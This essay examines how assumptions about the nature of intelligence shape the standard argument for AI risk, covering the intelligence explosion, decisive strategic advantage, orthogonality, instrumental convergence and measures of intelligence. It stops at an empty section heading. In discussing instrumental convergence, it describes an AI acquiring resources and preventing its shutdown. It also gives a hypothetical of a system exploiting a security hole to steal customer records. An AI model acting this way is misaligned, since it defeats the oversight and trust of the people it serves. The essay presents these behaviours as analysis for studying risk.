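# How assumptions about the nature of intelligence shape arguments about AI risk

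## The standard argument for AI risk and what it assumes about intelligence

The standard argument for AI risk is that machines far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, or a loss of similar size, even if nobody built them to do harm. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists developed it over about fifty years, and its best-known statement is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). It has since become a main reason people work on AI alignment, the attempt to give advanced systems goals that agree with human interests. Nearly every step of the argument contains the word "intelligence", and much of the dispute is about what that word has to mean for each step to hold.

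In outline there are three main claims and a premise that connects them:

1. Machines that are good enough at designing AI systems will build better ones, which will build better ones still, until some machine is far more intelligent than any human (the intelligence explosion).
2. A machine that far ahead could gain enough power to dominate everyone else (decisive strategic advantage).
3. A machine can be extremely intelligent and still have almost any final goal, including one with no place in it for human welfare (the orthogonality thesis).
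4. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival (instrumental convergence, the connecting premise).

If all four hold, a superintelligent machine whose goals differ from ours would probably compete with us for the things we need to live, and it would win.

In Muehlhauser and Helm's two-sentence version of the argument, a self-improving AI could become so much more powerful than humans that nobody could stop it, and if its goals differed from ours, the result could be disastrous. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Both of these shorter versions go directly from greater intelligence to greater power.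 The longer version treats them separately because a machine might have greater intelligence without greater power.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map of Bostrom's book, describes an intelligence explosion as "a serious possibility" and extinction as "a plausible default outcome" of one, but predicts neither.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The claim about the explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote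 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good was hopeful about this. His paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He raises the question of risk only in the proviso about docility, and he gives no argument in the passage that the machine would or would not be docile. Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage at the start of *The Singularity*, a philosophical study of the explosion, but stops just before the proviso. The rest of the standard argument is an attempt to explain why we can't count on the machine being docile.

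### Bostrom's terms

Superintelligence is Bostrom's successor to Good's ultraintelligent machine. Müller and Cannon quote his 2014 book, which defines it as a mind whose performance "greatly exceeds" that of people in "virtually all domains of interest". A system that outdid the best people at chemistry, diplomacy, comic writing and running a company would be partway to meeting this definition. A chess program would not qualify, however well it played. Wilks (2019), a critic of Bostrom, points out that the definition has to include many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. The definition concerns only performance, and Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligence would work internally and whether it would be conscious.

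The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position of superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". In the comments on Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States might have dominated the world if it had used its first atomic bombs on Soviet cities and gone on building more before the Soviet Union could recover. Another participant doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The encyclopedia entry adds that the advantage depends on an agent's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Whether a system has such an advantage therefore depends as much on the strength of everyone else as on its own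 abilities.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) sets out the two claims about goals. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. A brilliant planner might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom's reason is that searching for good plans works the same way whatever the plans are for. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and wants to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

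The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. An argument for risk also has to show that there is a fair chance of somebody building a machine with terrible goals. To support this, Bostrom says that a goal such as calculating the decimals of pi is probably easier to build into a machine than human values are. He asserts this more than he argues for it, and much of the risk argument depends on it.

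Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom discusses five: surviving, preserving one's current final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. A machine whose only goal is to calculate pi still has a reason to acquire more computers and to prevent people from switching it off. Even a limited goal may not limit the resources an agent uses. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using resources to recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it valued.

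He also lists conditions under which these reasons weaken. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and one that lacks cheap technology or has equally strong rivals may find that more resources are not worth pursuing. The paper presents the pursuit of unlimited resources as likely for a "singleton", a superintelligent agent that faces no serious opposition. The strongest form of instrumental convergence therefore assumes that some machine already has a decisive advantage.

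### Five things that intelligence might be

These claims rest on several ideas about what intelligence is. Five of them are easy to mistake for a single idea, though a person can accept some and reject the others.

The first assumption is that intelligence forms one scale, so that every mind, whether human, animal or artificial, has a place on a single line from less to more intelligent. Bostrom compares progress in AI to a train that will probably rush through "Humanville Station" without slowing down, which works as a comparison only if there is one track. Chalmers says that his argument, as he first states it, assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems. He grants that someone might deny either claim, and assumes both for simplicity until he can restate the argument without them. Bostrom's own categories make a single line look a little too simple. He describes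 three kinds of superintelligence, which come from speed, from many smaller minds working together, and from a higher quality of thought. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of his chapter on these kinds, each does best at different tasks, though any of them could eventually lead to the others.

Generality is the ability to cope with many different kinds of problem. In his 2014 book, Bostrom describes general intelligence as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. Being general is different from being measurable on a single scale, though people often confuse the two. Chess programs can be ranked precisely by their results against each other although they can only play chess, and a person could be competent in every field without any one number summing up that competence.

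The argument also depends on how far intelligence can grow. Chalmers describes a machine that needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. Because each generation thinks twice as fast as the last, the waiting times in ordinary time are two years, one year, six months and so on, giving infinitely many generations within four years. Chalmers acknowledges that physics rules this out, since a finite supply of energy alone would stop the process. An intelligence explosion requires only that the limit is not near, and he thinks it unlikely, on the face of it, that human brains are close to what is physically possible. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), written partly to extend Chalmers's discussion, also considers possible bounds on intelligence and distinguishes growth in speed from growth in intelligence itself.

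A mind could keep becoming more intelligent while its results stopped improving, so a limit on what intelligence can achieve is separate from a limit on how intelligent a mind can become. For example, Yudkowsky (2016), in the encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent*, notes that a superintelligence could not beat a human at tic-tac-toe played by its formal rules. It could only play perfectly, as many children can. The standard argument relies on high returns to intelligence in two places. In research, more intelligent designers must be able to make correspondingly better designs, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. In the struggle for power, better plans must win even against opponents with more money, greater numbers or an established position. The Oxford Martin School's description of *Superintelligence* (2014) supports high returns by arguing that humans owe their dominance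 to their brains, that the fate of gorillas now depends more on us than on them, and that our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. This comparison is only one case, and the human advantage took a very long time to build up.

The last idea is that intelligence is mere skill at finding means. In the 2012 paper, Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how little this includes. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he will choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but argues that the man might be a superb planner and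 therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. A broader notion of intelligence would include understanding, reflection on one's goals and sensitivity to moral reasons, and by that standard the man lacks something. Müller and Cannon object that the standard argument needs a broader, more human kind of intelligence in one premise and the narrow kind in another.

### Capability, propensity and power

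Even when people agree on what "intelligence" means, they can still confuse what a system can do, what it tends to do and what it is in a position to bring about. A system might program better than nearly any professional but be unable to load a dishwasher reliably, even with a good robot arm.

A capability is something a system can do under suitable conditions, such as finding a security hole in a piece of software. A system's capability profile lists all its capabilities, with a level for each. Yudkowsky grades machine performance in each domain, from subhuman through par-human and two grades of superhuman to optimal, where nothing could do better. Our imaginary system might be strongly superhuman at finding security holes, about par-human at writing business letters, and subhuman at handling crockery. An average of these levels would describe it badly, because a system that handled objects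 well but programmed poorly could have the same average and would pose quite different dangers.

Propensity is what a system tends to do with its capabilities. Suppose a company asks two systems with identical capabilities to test its software, and both find the same security hole. One reports it, while the other uses it to break in and copy the customer records. The difference may come from how their developers trained them, and no test of programming skill alone would reveal it.

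A system's power is how much it can change in the world in its current situation. An AI that is brilliant at programming but physically clumsy has very little power on a sealed computer. With a bank account, a network connection and the passwords to a thousand firms' servers, it would have a great deal, even though its abilities would be the same. Its clumsiness would also matter less, because it could pay people to do physical tasks such as loading dishwashers.

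Chalmers makes a similar division in a footnote. He writes that someone with the capacity to do something will do it when they are sufficiently motivated and circumstances are reasonably favourable. He concedes that the line between poor circumstances and missing capacity is blurred, since a shortage of resources can count as either.

In the standard argument, the intelligence explosion is a claim about capability, decisive strategic advantage is a claim about power, and instrumental convergence is a claim about propensity. The orthogonality thesis denies that capability determines an agent's final goals. Evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable therefore bears directly on the intelligence explosion and only indirectly on the other three claims.

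### The three claims and the five properties

Critics' objections vary by claim. A "yes" below means that critics say the claim needs the property, and a "no" means that they don't usually argue that it does.

| Claim | One scale | Generality | No nearby ceiling on growth | No ceiling on what it buys | Mere skill at means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes: "more intelligent" must mean the same thing in every generation | Yes, according to Müller and Cannon | Yes: growth must continue well past the human level | Yes, in research: better designers must keep producing better designs | No |
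| Decisive strategic advantage | Yes, if "much smarter" is to mean ahead in everything that matters | Yes: a weak spot would give rivals an opening | Yes, but only far enough to open a large lead | Yes, in conflict, trade and politics | No: Müller and Cannon ask whether it would even be enough |
| Orthogonality thesis | In part: "any level" suggests a scale, and Müller and Cannon doubt that one dimension will do | No: Müller and Cannon think that general intelligence makes the thesis less credible | No | No | Yes, according to Müller and Cannon |

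## Whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale

A claim that one mind is "more intelligent" than another can have three strengths. The weakest is a ranking, which puts minds in order without measuring the distances between them, like the finishing order of a race. An interval scale adds steps of equal size, as in Celsius, where the gap between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the gap between 20 and 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as weight does, and "ten times as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale. Celsius has no true zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

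Writers on AI risk make claims that require ordinal, interval and ratio scales of intelligence. The claim that a machine is smarter than any human requires only an ordinal scale, which ranks things. Chalmers says that AI++, his label for far-greater-than-human AI, is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond a mouse. That compares two distances, so it requires an interval scale. Calling a machine "orders of magnitude smarter" requires a ratio scale, because an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Chalmers's example of a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker also requires a ratio scale.

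After hearing Chalmers speak, a writer at the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) objected that nobody could tell human-level AI from AI+ (greater than human) or AI++ (far greater) without measuring intelligence quantitatively. This is right about AI++ but too strong for AI+, which only has to rank higher than human-level AI. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the explosion argument, takes any singularity hypothesis to name a quantity, in this case general intelligence, and to claim that its growth will accelerate. Growth accelerates when each period's gain is larger than the last, and a ranking does not show the size of gains.

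Chalmers's argument depends on measuring how much more intelligent one machine is than another, not just ranking them. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of improvements, each much smaller than the last, would approach a limit and never pass it. Chalmers replied that his definitions exclude such a series, because every generation must exceed the one before by at least a fixed amount, δ. But if we have only a ranking, we could label five generations 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. Both sets of labels put the machines in the right order, but the first shows steady growth and the second shows growth dying out. The condition about δ is therefore meaningful only if something other than our choice of labels fixes the size of a step.

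IQ scores don't settle whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Test designers set the average at 100 and space the other scores by how rare they are among people, with 15 points to a standard deviation, so a person with an IQ of 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as the average person. Chalmers uses IQ points in his reply to the economist Robin Hanson, who had suggested that rising test scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ levels on their own. Chalmers calculates that at three points a decade, people would gain 90 points in 300 years, which he counts as AI+ at best. That gain would bring the average person to 190 on today's scale, six standard deviations above the current average, a score that about one person in a billion would reach now. There is almost nobody above that level to calibrate a test on, and it is unclear what another ten points would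 mean.

### Two weightings, two rankings

Even a simple ranking runs into trouble, because intelligence covers many abilities and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Take three imaginary systems with scores out of 100:

| | Programming | Persuasion | Handling objects | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 68 |
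| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System C | 95 | 70 | 60 | 75 | 84 |

With equal weights, B is more intelligent than A. But a person who worries mainly about AI that writes better AI might just as reasonably give programming 60 per cent of the weight, which would make A more intelligent than B.

Agreeing on the weights would not be enough either. Suppose the examiners replace the test of handling objects with a harder one, on which A scores 5 and B scores 10. B is still better at handling objects, but the equal-weight averages are now 45 for A and about 43 for B, so A now ranks above B. Averages make sense only if a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another, which is the problem of equal steps again.

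System C is at least as good as A and B at everything and better than each of them at something, so it ranks above both under any weighting that gives each ability some weight. A harder test would not change that. Decision theorists call this dominance, a term that here has nothing to do with power. Dominance gives only a partial ranking, because C ranks above A and B but neither A nor B ranks above the other.

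A small change in one score can end strict dominance. If C scored 59 at handling objects, it would no longer dominate B, even though B would have the higher average only if handling objects took up more than nine tenths of the weight, which hardly anyone would defend. A looser kind of partial ranking allows for this by placing one system above another when it has the higher average under every weighting that a sensible person would propose.

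### A formula for universal intelligence

It would help to have a weighting that nobody had to choose. The best-known attempt to find one starts from a definition by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

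- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action. It could be a program, or a person pressing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and it wins a dollar if it is right.
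- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The length depends on the "reference machine" that runs the program, which amounts to a choice of programming language.

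The term $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit in its program. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test should answer 10, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

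The formula produces some sensible results. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats them scores higher. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They don't know where humans would rank, and wonder whether some machine learning algorithms might do about as well.

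The scores don't help explain what it would mean for one agent to be "orders of magnitude" more intelligent than another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every agent's score lies strictly between 0 and 1. They call it natural to choose weights that give an agent acting at random a score of one half, in which case no agent could score even twice as high.

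Nobody can calculate the scores exactly, because no program can compute $K$ in every case. Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes a practical test hard to build. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. If that objection is right, the weighting of environments is a choice.

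The reference machine is a choice too. This choice matters little for complexity itself, because a program for one machine will run on another once we add a translator, so $K$ changes by at most the translator's length. But $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a 100-bit translator could change an environment's weight by a factor of up to $2^{100}$, or about a million trillion trillion. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a new reference machine can change the order of agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine is simple.

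Leike and Hutter show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They start with AIXI, the theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They then construct an environment where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward for ever and any other first move leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. On that machine, the original AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that makes a different first move scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as one likes.

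These machines are rigged, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Their result shows that the mathematics alone cannot determine the weighting, though it doesn't show that scores for ordinary agents vary much between ordinary reference machines. Somebody therefore has to decide which machines count as natural, and no one has found a satisfactory definition. Requiring short translators to and from a standard machine would still leave somebody to choose the standard.

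Another theorem in the same paper limits ranking by dominance. If we count every environment a computer could simulate, no agent dominates any other, because wherever two agents would act differently, some environment leads them to that point and then rewards one choice forever and the other never. System C dominated System B only because we limited the comparison to three abilities. Ranking by dominance therefore still depends on what we choose to count, even though it requires no weights.

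### Strange intelligence and savant systems

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the "linear model", on which all intelligent beings fall, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. They define intelligence, much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general the more kinds of goals and environments it covers. They argue that no one can combine a system's results across these goals and environments into a single score without making arbitrary choices. A researcher could list every type of task, weight them, and add a penalty for gross incompetence at something important, but there would always be another model that is about as plausible and gives the same system a very different score.

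The usual remedy is to take human abilities as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that this standard keeps changing, since people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines mastered it. It also favours our own species. People learn languages easily but have very small working memories and read slowly, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Faulting a chess program for not finding its way to city hall is a little like faulting people for their poor echolocation.

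If one real capacity lay behind performance on all tasks, researchers could measure it without having to choose how much weight to give each task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a capacity exists, though there is some statistical evidence for a common factor in AI benchmark scores. They see no good reason to group together recognising objects in a cluttered room, grasping with five fingers and solving verbal puzzles. They say that IQ tests may track broader abilities in humans, but that language models' scores above the human average are not evidence that the models are as widely competent as people.

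Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes capable of both deep insight and bizarre error within one domain. An image classifier that is right nearly all the time may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. On a linear model, which places intelligence on a single scale, such an error would prove that the system was far less intelligent than humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare it to an optical illusion, which we don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

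In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) uses the term "savant system" for AI with extreme abilities and significant deficits compared with humans. Her examples are the chatbots of the GPT-4 period, which could write ten pages in seconds but also invented facts and tended to agree with whatever the user already believed. She groups savant systems with superintelligence as "hyperintelligence", and argues that AI could become superintelligent without matching the ordinary human range of abilities. To match it, developers would have to make their systems worse at some things, and they have no reason to. She thinks that people who expect a humanlike AI to come first could miss what is already happening.

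If intelligence could be measured on a single scale, a system that rose from below human level to above it would have to pass through a point of overall equality with humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that intelligence has a well-defined maximum or point of equality. If they are right, AI has no human-level point to pass through, unlike in Bostrom's image of a train rushing through Humanville Station. That is no comfort to anyone worried about AI risk, because people would lose a moment they might have treated as a warning.

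The argument about Model X and Model Y shows that no single weighting is correct, but plausible weightings can still agree. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess programs are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and they quote Bostrom's 2014 remark that the best AI of the time was far below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric". Both comparisons hold across most or all plausible weightings without requiring one side to win at every task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep outperforming machines at some things as long as the two work differently. The problem of weights doesn't support this prediction about engineering, because the weights wouldn't matter if a machine beat us at every task being compared.

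### Whether a human-centred measure is good enough

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it will distort intelligence itself. Chalmers replied that such a measure will at least capture something we care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He added that the argument may also work on a less human-centred measure that humans did not devise.

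This is a good answer to Dennett. A scale that leaves out echolocation may be unfair to dolphins, but a person who wants to know whether machines could take control of human affairs can leave it out. It answers Chilson and Schwitzgebel less completely, because they object that there are many human-centred measures and that these conflict. Someone who cares most about programming and someone who cares most about robots that can do housework will rank Systems A and B in opposite orders.

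A specific question narrows the choice of weights for different abilities. If the question is whether AI could speed up AI research, programming counts for a lot and handling crockery for very little. Negotiation and war call for different weights, so a system might be ahead of humans on a measure suited to research and behind on one suited to negotiation or war. A lead on the research measure therefore doesn't establish a lead in a struggle for power.

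### What a partial ranking allows

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does not require a single scale of intelligence, because it compares machines with people separately in each domain. A superintelligence "greatly exceeds" people in "virtually all domains of interest". This requires some measure of distance within each domain, but that is easier to find than a single scale for intelligence. In chess, for example, a player with a 200-point rating lead is expected to score about three quarters of the points in a match, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters.

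Without a single scale for intelligence, we can't say how far apart two minds are overall, or identify a particular day on which AI passes the human level. Bostrom notes that bats interpret sonar better than humans do, so humans aren't better than bats at everything. Humans still rank above bats on every weighting of abilities a sensible person would propose, but we can't say how far above, so there is no distance for a machine to match.

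Two systems that can't be ranked by intelligence aren't necessarily equal, and one could still harm the other. For example, a machine could be far better than any person at breaking into computers but much worse at running a kitchen. It would rank neither above nor below people overall, but it could still do a great deal of damage.

A partial ranking also restricts what counts as progress from one generation of machines to the next. Suppose three generations take tests of programming, persuasion and planning. The first scores 3, 2 and 1, the second scores 1, 3 and 2, and the third scores 2, 1 and 3. Each generation beats the one before it on two of the three tests, but the first also beats the third on two, so winning most of the tests at each step doesn't show that the machines are improving overall. Without a common scale, we can be sure that successive machines are getting more intelligent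 only if each one matches or beats its predecessor on every ability that matters.

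## The intelligence explosion argument and whether it needs a single scale

Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion argument involves successive generations of machines, which raises the question of what makes one generation more intelligent than the last. He recognized this problem and gave the argument twice, once with a single measure of intelligence and once without.

### Three premises and their defeaters

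Besides AI+ (greater than human) and AI++ (far greater), Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it by 2100 at somewhat over half.

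Chalmers calls the first premise the equivalence premise. He supports it mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would count as AI. He also argues that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers should be able to do the same much faster. In his 2012 reply to critics, he gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that our own existence is weak evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, but anyone who asks about it must live on one of them. The simulation argument also requires no scale of intelligence, because an accurate copy of a person's mind would match that person on any test.

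The second premise, the extension premise, depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at reproduction wouldn't make the children more intelligent. Copying brains isn't extendible either, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. Brain copying, the method that best supports the first premise, therefore does little to support the second. Chalmers expects machine learning or artificial evolution to provide an extendible method, perhaps with help from simulated people working on the problem at high speed.

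The third is the amplification premise, which rests on Good's reasoning that each machine can design a better one.

All three premises include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a war, an energy shortage, a law against the research, or a machine's reluctance to build a successor. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are this kind of reluctance and deliberate prevention. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the US government might block the research, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then build such systems first.

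The writer at Rationally Speaking also complained that this qualification, as Chalmers explained it in his lecture, reduced the argument to the claim that the explosion will happen unless something stops it. Chalmers's published definition of a defeater is narrower. Under that definition, a war that ended computer research would be a defeater, but a discovery that cleverer machines are no better at designing machines would not, because it would show that the third premise is false.

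### When the gains get smaller

The amplification premise depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent designers make correspondingly better designs. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. He suggests making δ, the least by which each generation must beat its maker, a ratio, such as 10 per cent. He considers how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Here are the two cases for machines that start at 100:

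| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

With steady gains, the machines pass 100 times the starting level at generation 49, and Chalmers suggests that about this multiple might count as superintelligence. If the gains halve each generation, the machines keep improving forever but never reach 1.22 times the starting level.

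McDermott (2012) used this kind of series against the argument in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*. Chalmers correctly replies that his definition of δ excludes such a series, but this moves the problem to his premise that every generation produces a significantly better one. If gains do halve, some generation will improve on its maker by less than δ, and the premise will be false. Chalmers accepts that critics can attack this premise, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators in the symposium on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

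Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, includes a series of gains that shrink but add up without limit. If the first generation gains 10 points, the second 10/2, the third 10/3 and so on, the total eventually passes any level, but it takes more than 12,000 generations to reach 100 points. Evidence that gains are shrinking is therefore not enough to rule out an explosion, and a proof that their total has no limit would not show that one will happen soon.

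Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says their design abilities differed by relatively little, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is some evidence that a little more talent can produce much better results, but it is weaker evidence for the thesis, because Turing's computer was not better than Turing at designing computers. Chalmers adds that cleverer systems should find new methods when the old ones run out, so they would not be limited to small improvements on a single design.

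A teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion pointed out that Good's reasoning could apply to teaching. Chalmers wrote out the parody, in which a "superteacher" who surpasses every existing teacher could teach even better teachers, so there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. People have been training teachers for thousands of years without one. Chalmers suggests that pupils' brains impose limits, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't establish that an intelligence explosion would happen. Defenders of Good's argument have to show that designing machines differs from teaching, perhaps because engineers can enlarge a computer but teachers can't enlarge a pupil's brain.

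### The argument without the word "intelligence"

In the second version of the argument, Chalmers replaces intelligence with two capacities. The first, G, is "self-amplifying", meaning systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it. The second, H, is an ability we care about that rises once G has risen far enough. He suggests programming ability as an example of G and some specific kind of reasoning as an example of H. If we can build machines that program better than we do, and they can do the same in turn, programming ability will explode and the reasoning ability will increase with it.

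He also gives a formal definition. Let $G(x)$ be how much of the capacity a system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the most that $x$ could give to a system it built. Then G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold:

$$G'(\text{us}) > G(\text{us})$$

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \geq \frac{G(a)}{G(b)} \quad \text{whenever } G(a) > G(b)$$

The first condition is that we can build something with more G than we have. The second is the proportionality thesis, applied to a single ability and only to the line of systems that starts with us. Suppose human programmers score 100 and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine scores 10 per cent higher than they do, so by the second condition the best machine it can build scores at least 10 per cent higher than 110, which is 121.

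The link to H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in H takes a thousandfold rise in G, the argument still works, but with G growing by 10 per cent each generation, the rise in H takes 73 generations rather than 49. Chalmers adds that the relations only have to hold for one type of machine, and only for as many generations as the argument needs.

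This version doesn't assume that minds have an overall level of intelligence, so it doesn't require deciding how much weight to give programming relative to persuasion. It also avoids the problem that the second generation could beat the first on most tests, and the third beat the second, while the first beats the third. That can't happen when there is only one test. The machine that starts the process does not have to be general, and Chalmers notes that in principle it could be below the human level overall. For such reasons, *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a summary of the debate on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, called the dispute over whether general intelligence exists "a red herring".

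The restatement still requires G to be measurable, and the second condition compares ratios, so ranking programmers from worst to best would not be enough. Chess shows how much can depend on the scale. Forethought explains that chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line when measured by Elo, the standard player ratings. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure based on the odds of winning, and on that measure the same improvement is exponential. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, and says we should use measures that fit our intuitions. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter shows that rescaling can also produce an explosion. He imagines chess programs whose scores approach 1, which represents perfect play. If we replace each score $I$ with $1/(1-I)$, a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at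 0.999 scores 1,000, and the scores go to infinity although the play is only getting closer to perfect. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

Whether H rises with G also remains to be shown. In the first version, intelligence played both roles, so anyone who accepted that it would explode could easily assume that everything we associate with it would rise too. In the second version, somebody has to argue for each ability separately. Chalmers lists abilities people might care about, including doing science, making weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. He says many or most of them don't amplify themselves, so they will explode only if they rise with something that does. He finds this more plausible for science than for happiness. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but he warns that the same may not be true of machines.

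His fallback is that the machine with G doesn't need H itself, as long as it can build other machines that have it. A superb AI designer with no talent for military strategy might design a superb strategist. This makes the link more plausible, but the designer also has to choose to build the strategist. It may also need more than design skill, such as good records of past wars to train the strategist on.

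The dispute about general intelligence is therefore irrelevant only to whether some ability could explode. The argument about risk requires the explosion to reach abilities that would let a machine do serious harm, and general intelligence, if it existed, would be a reason to expect that.

### Whether intelligence can feed on itself

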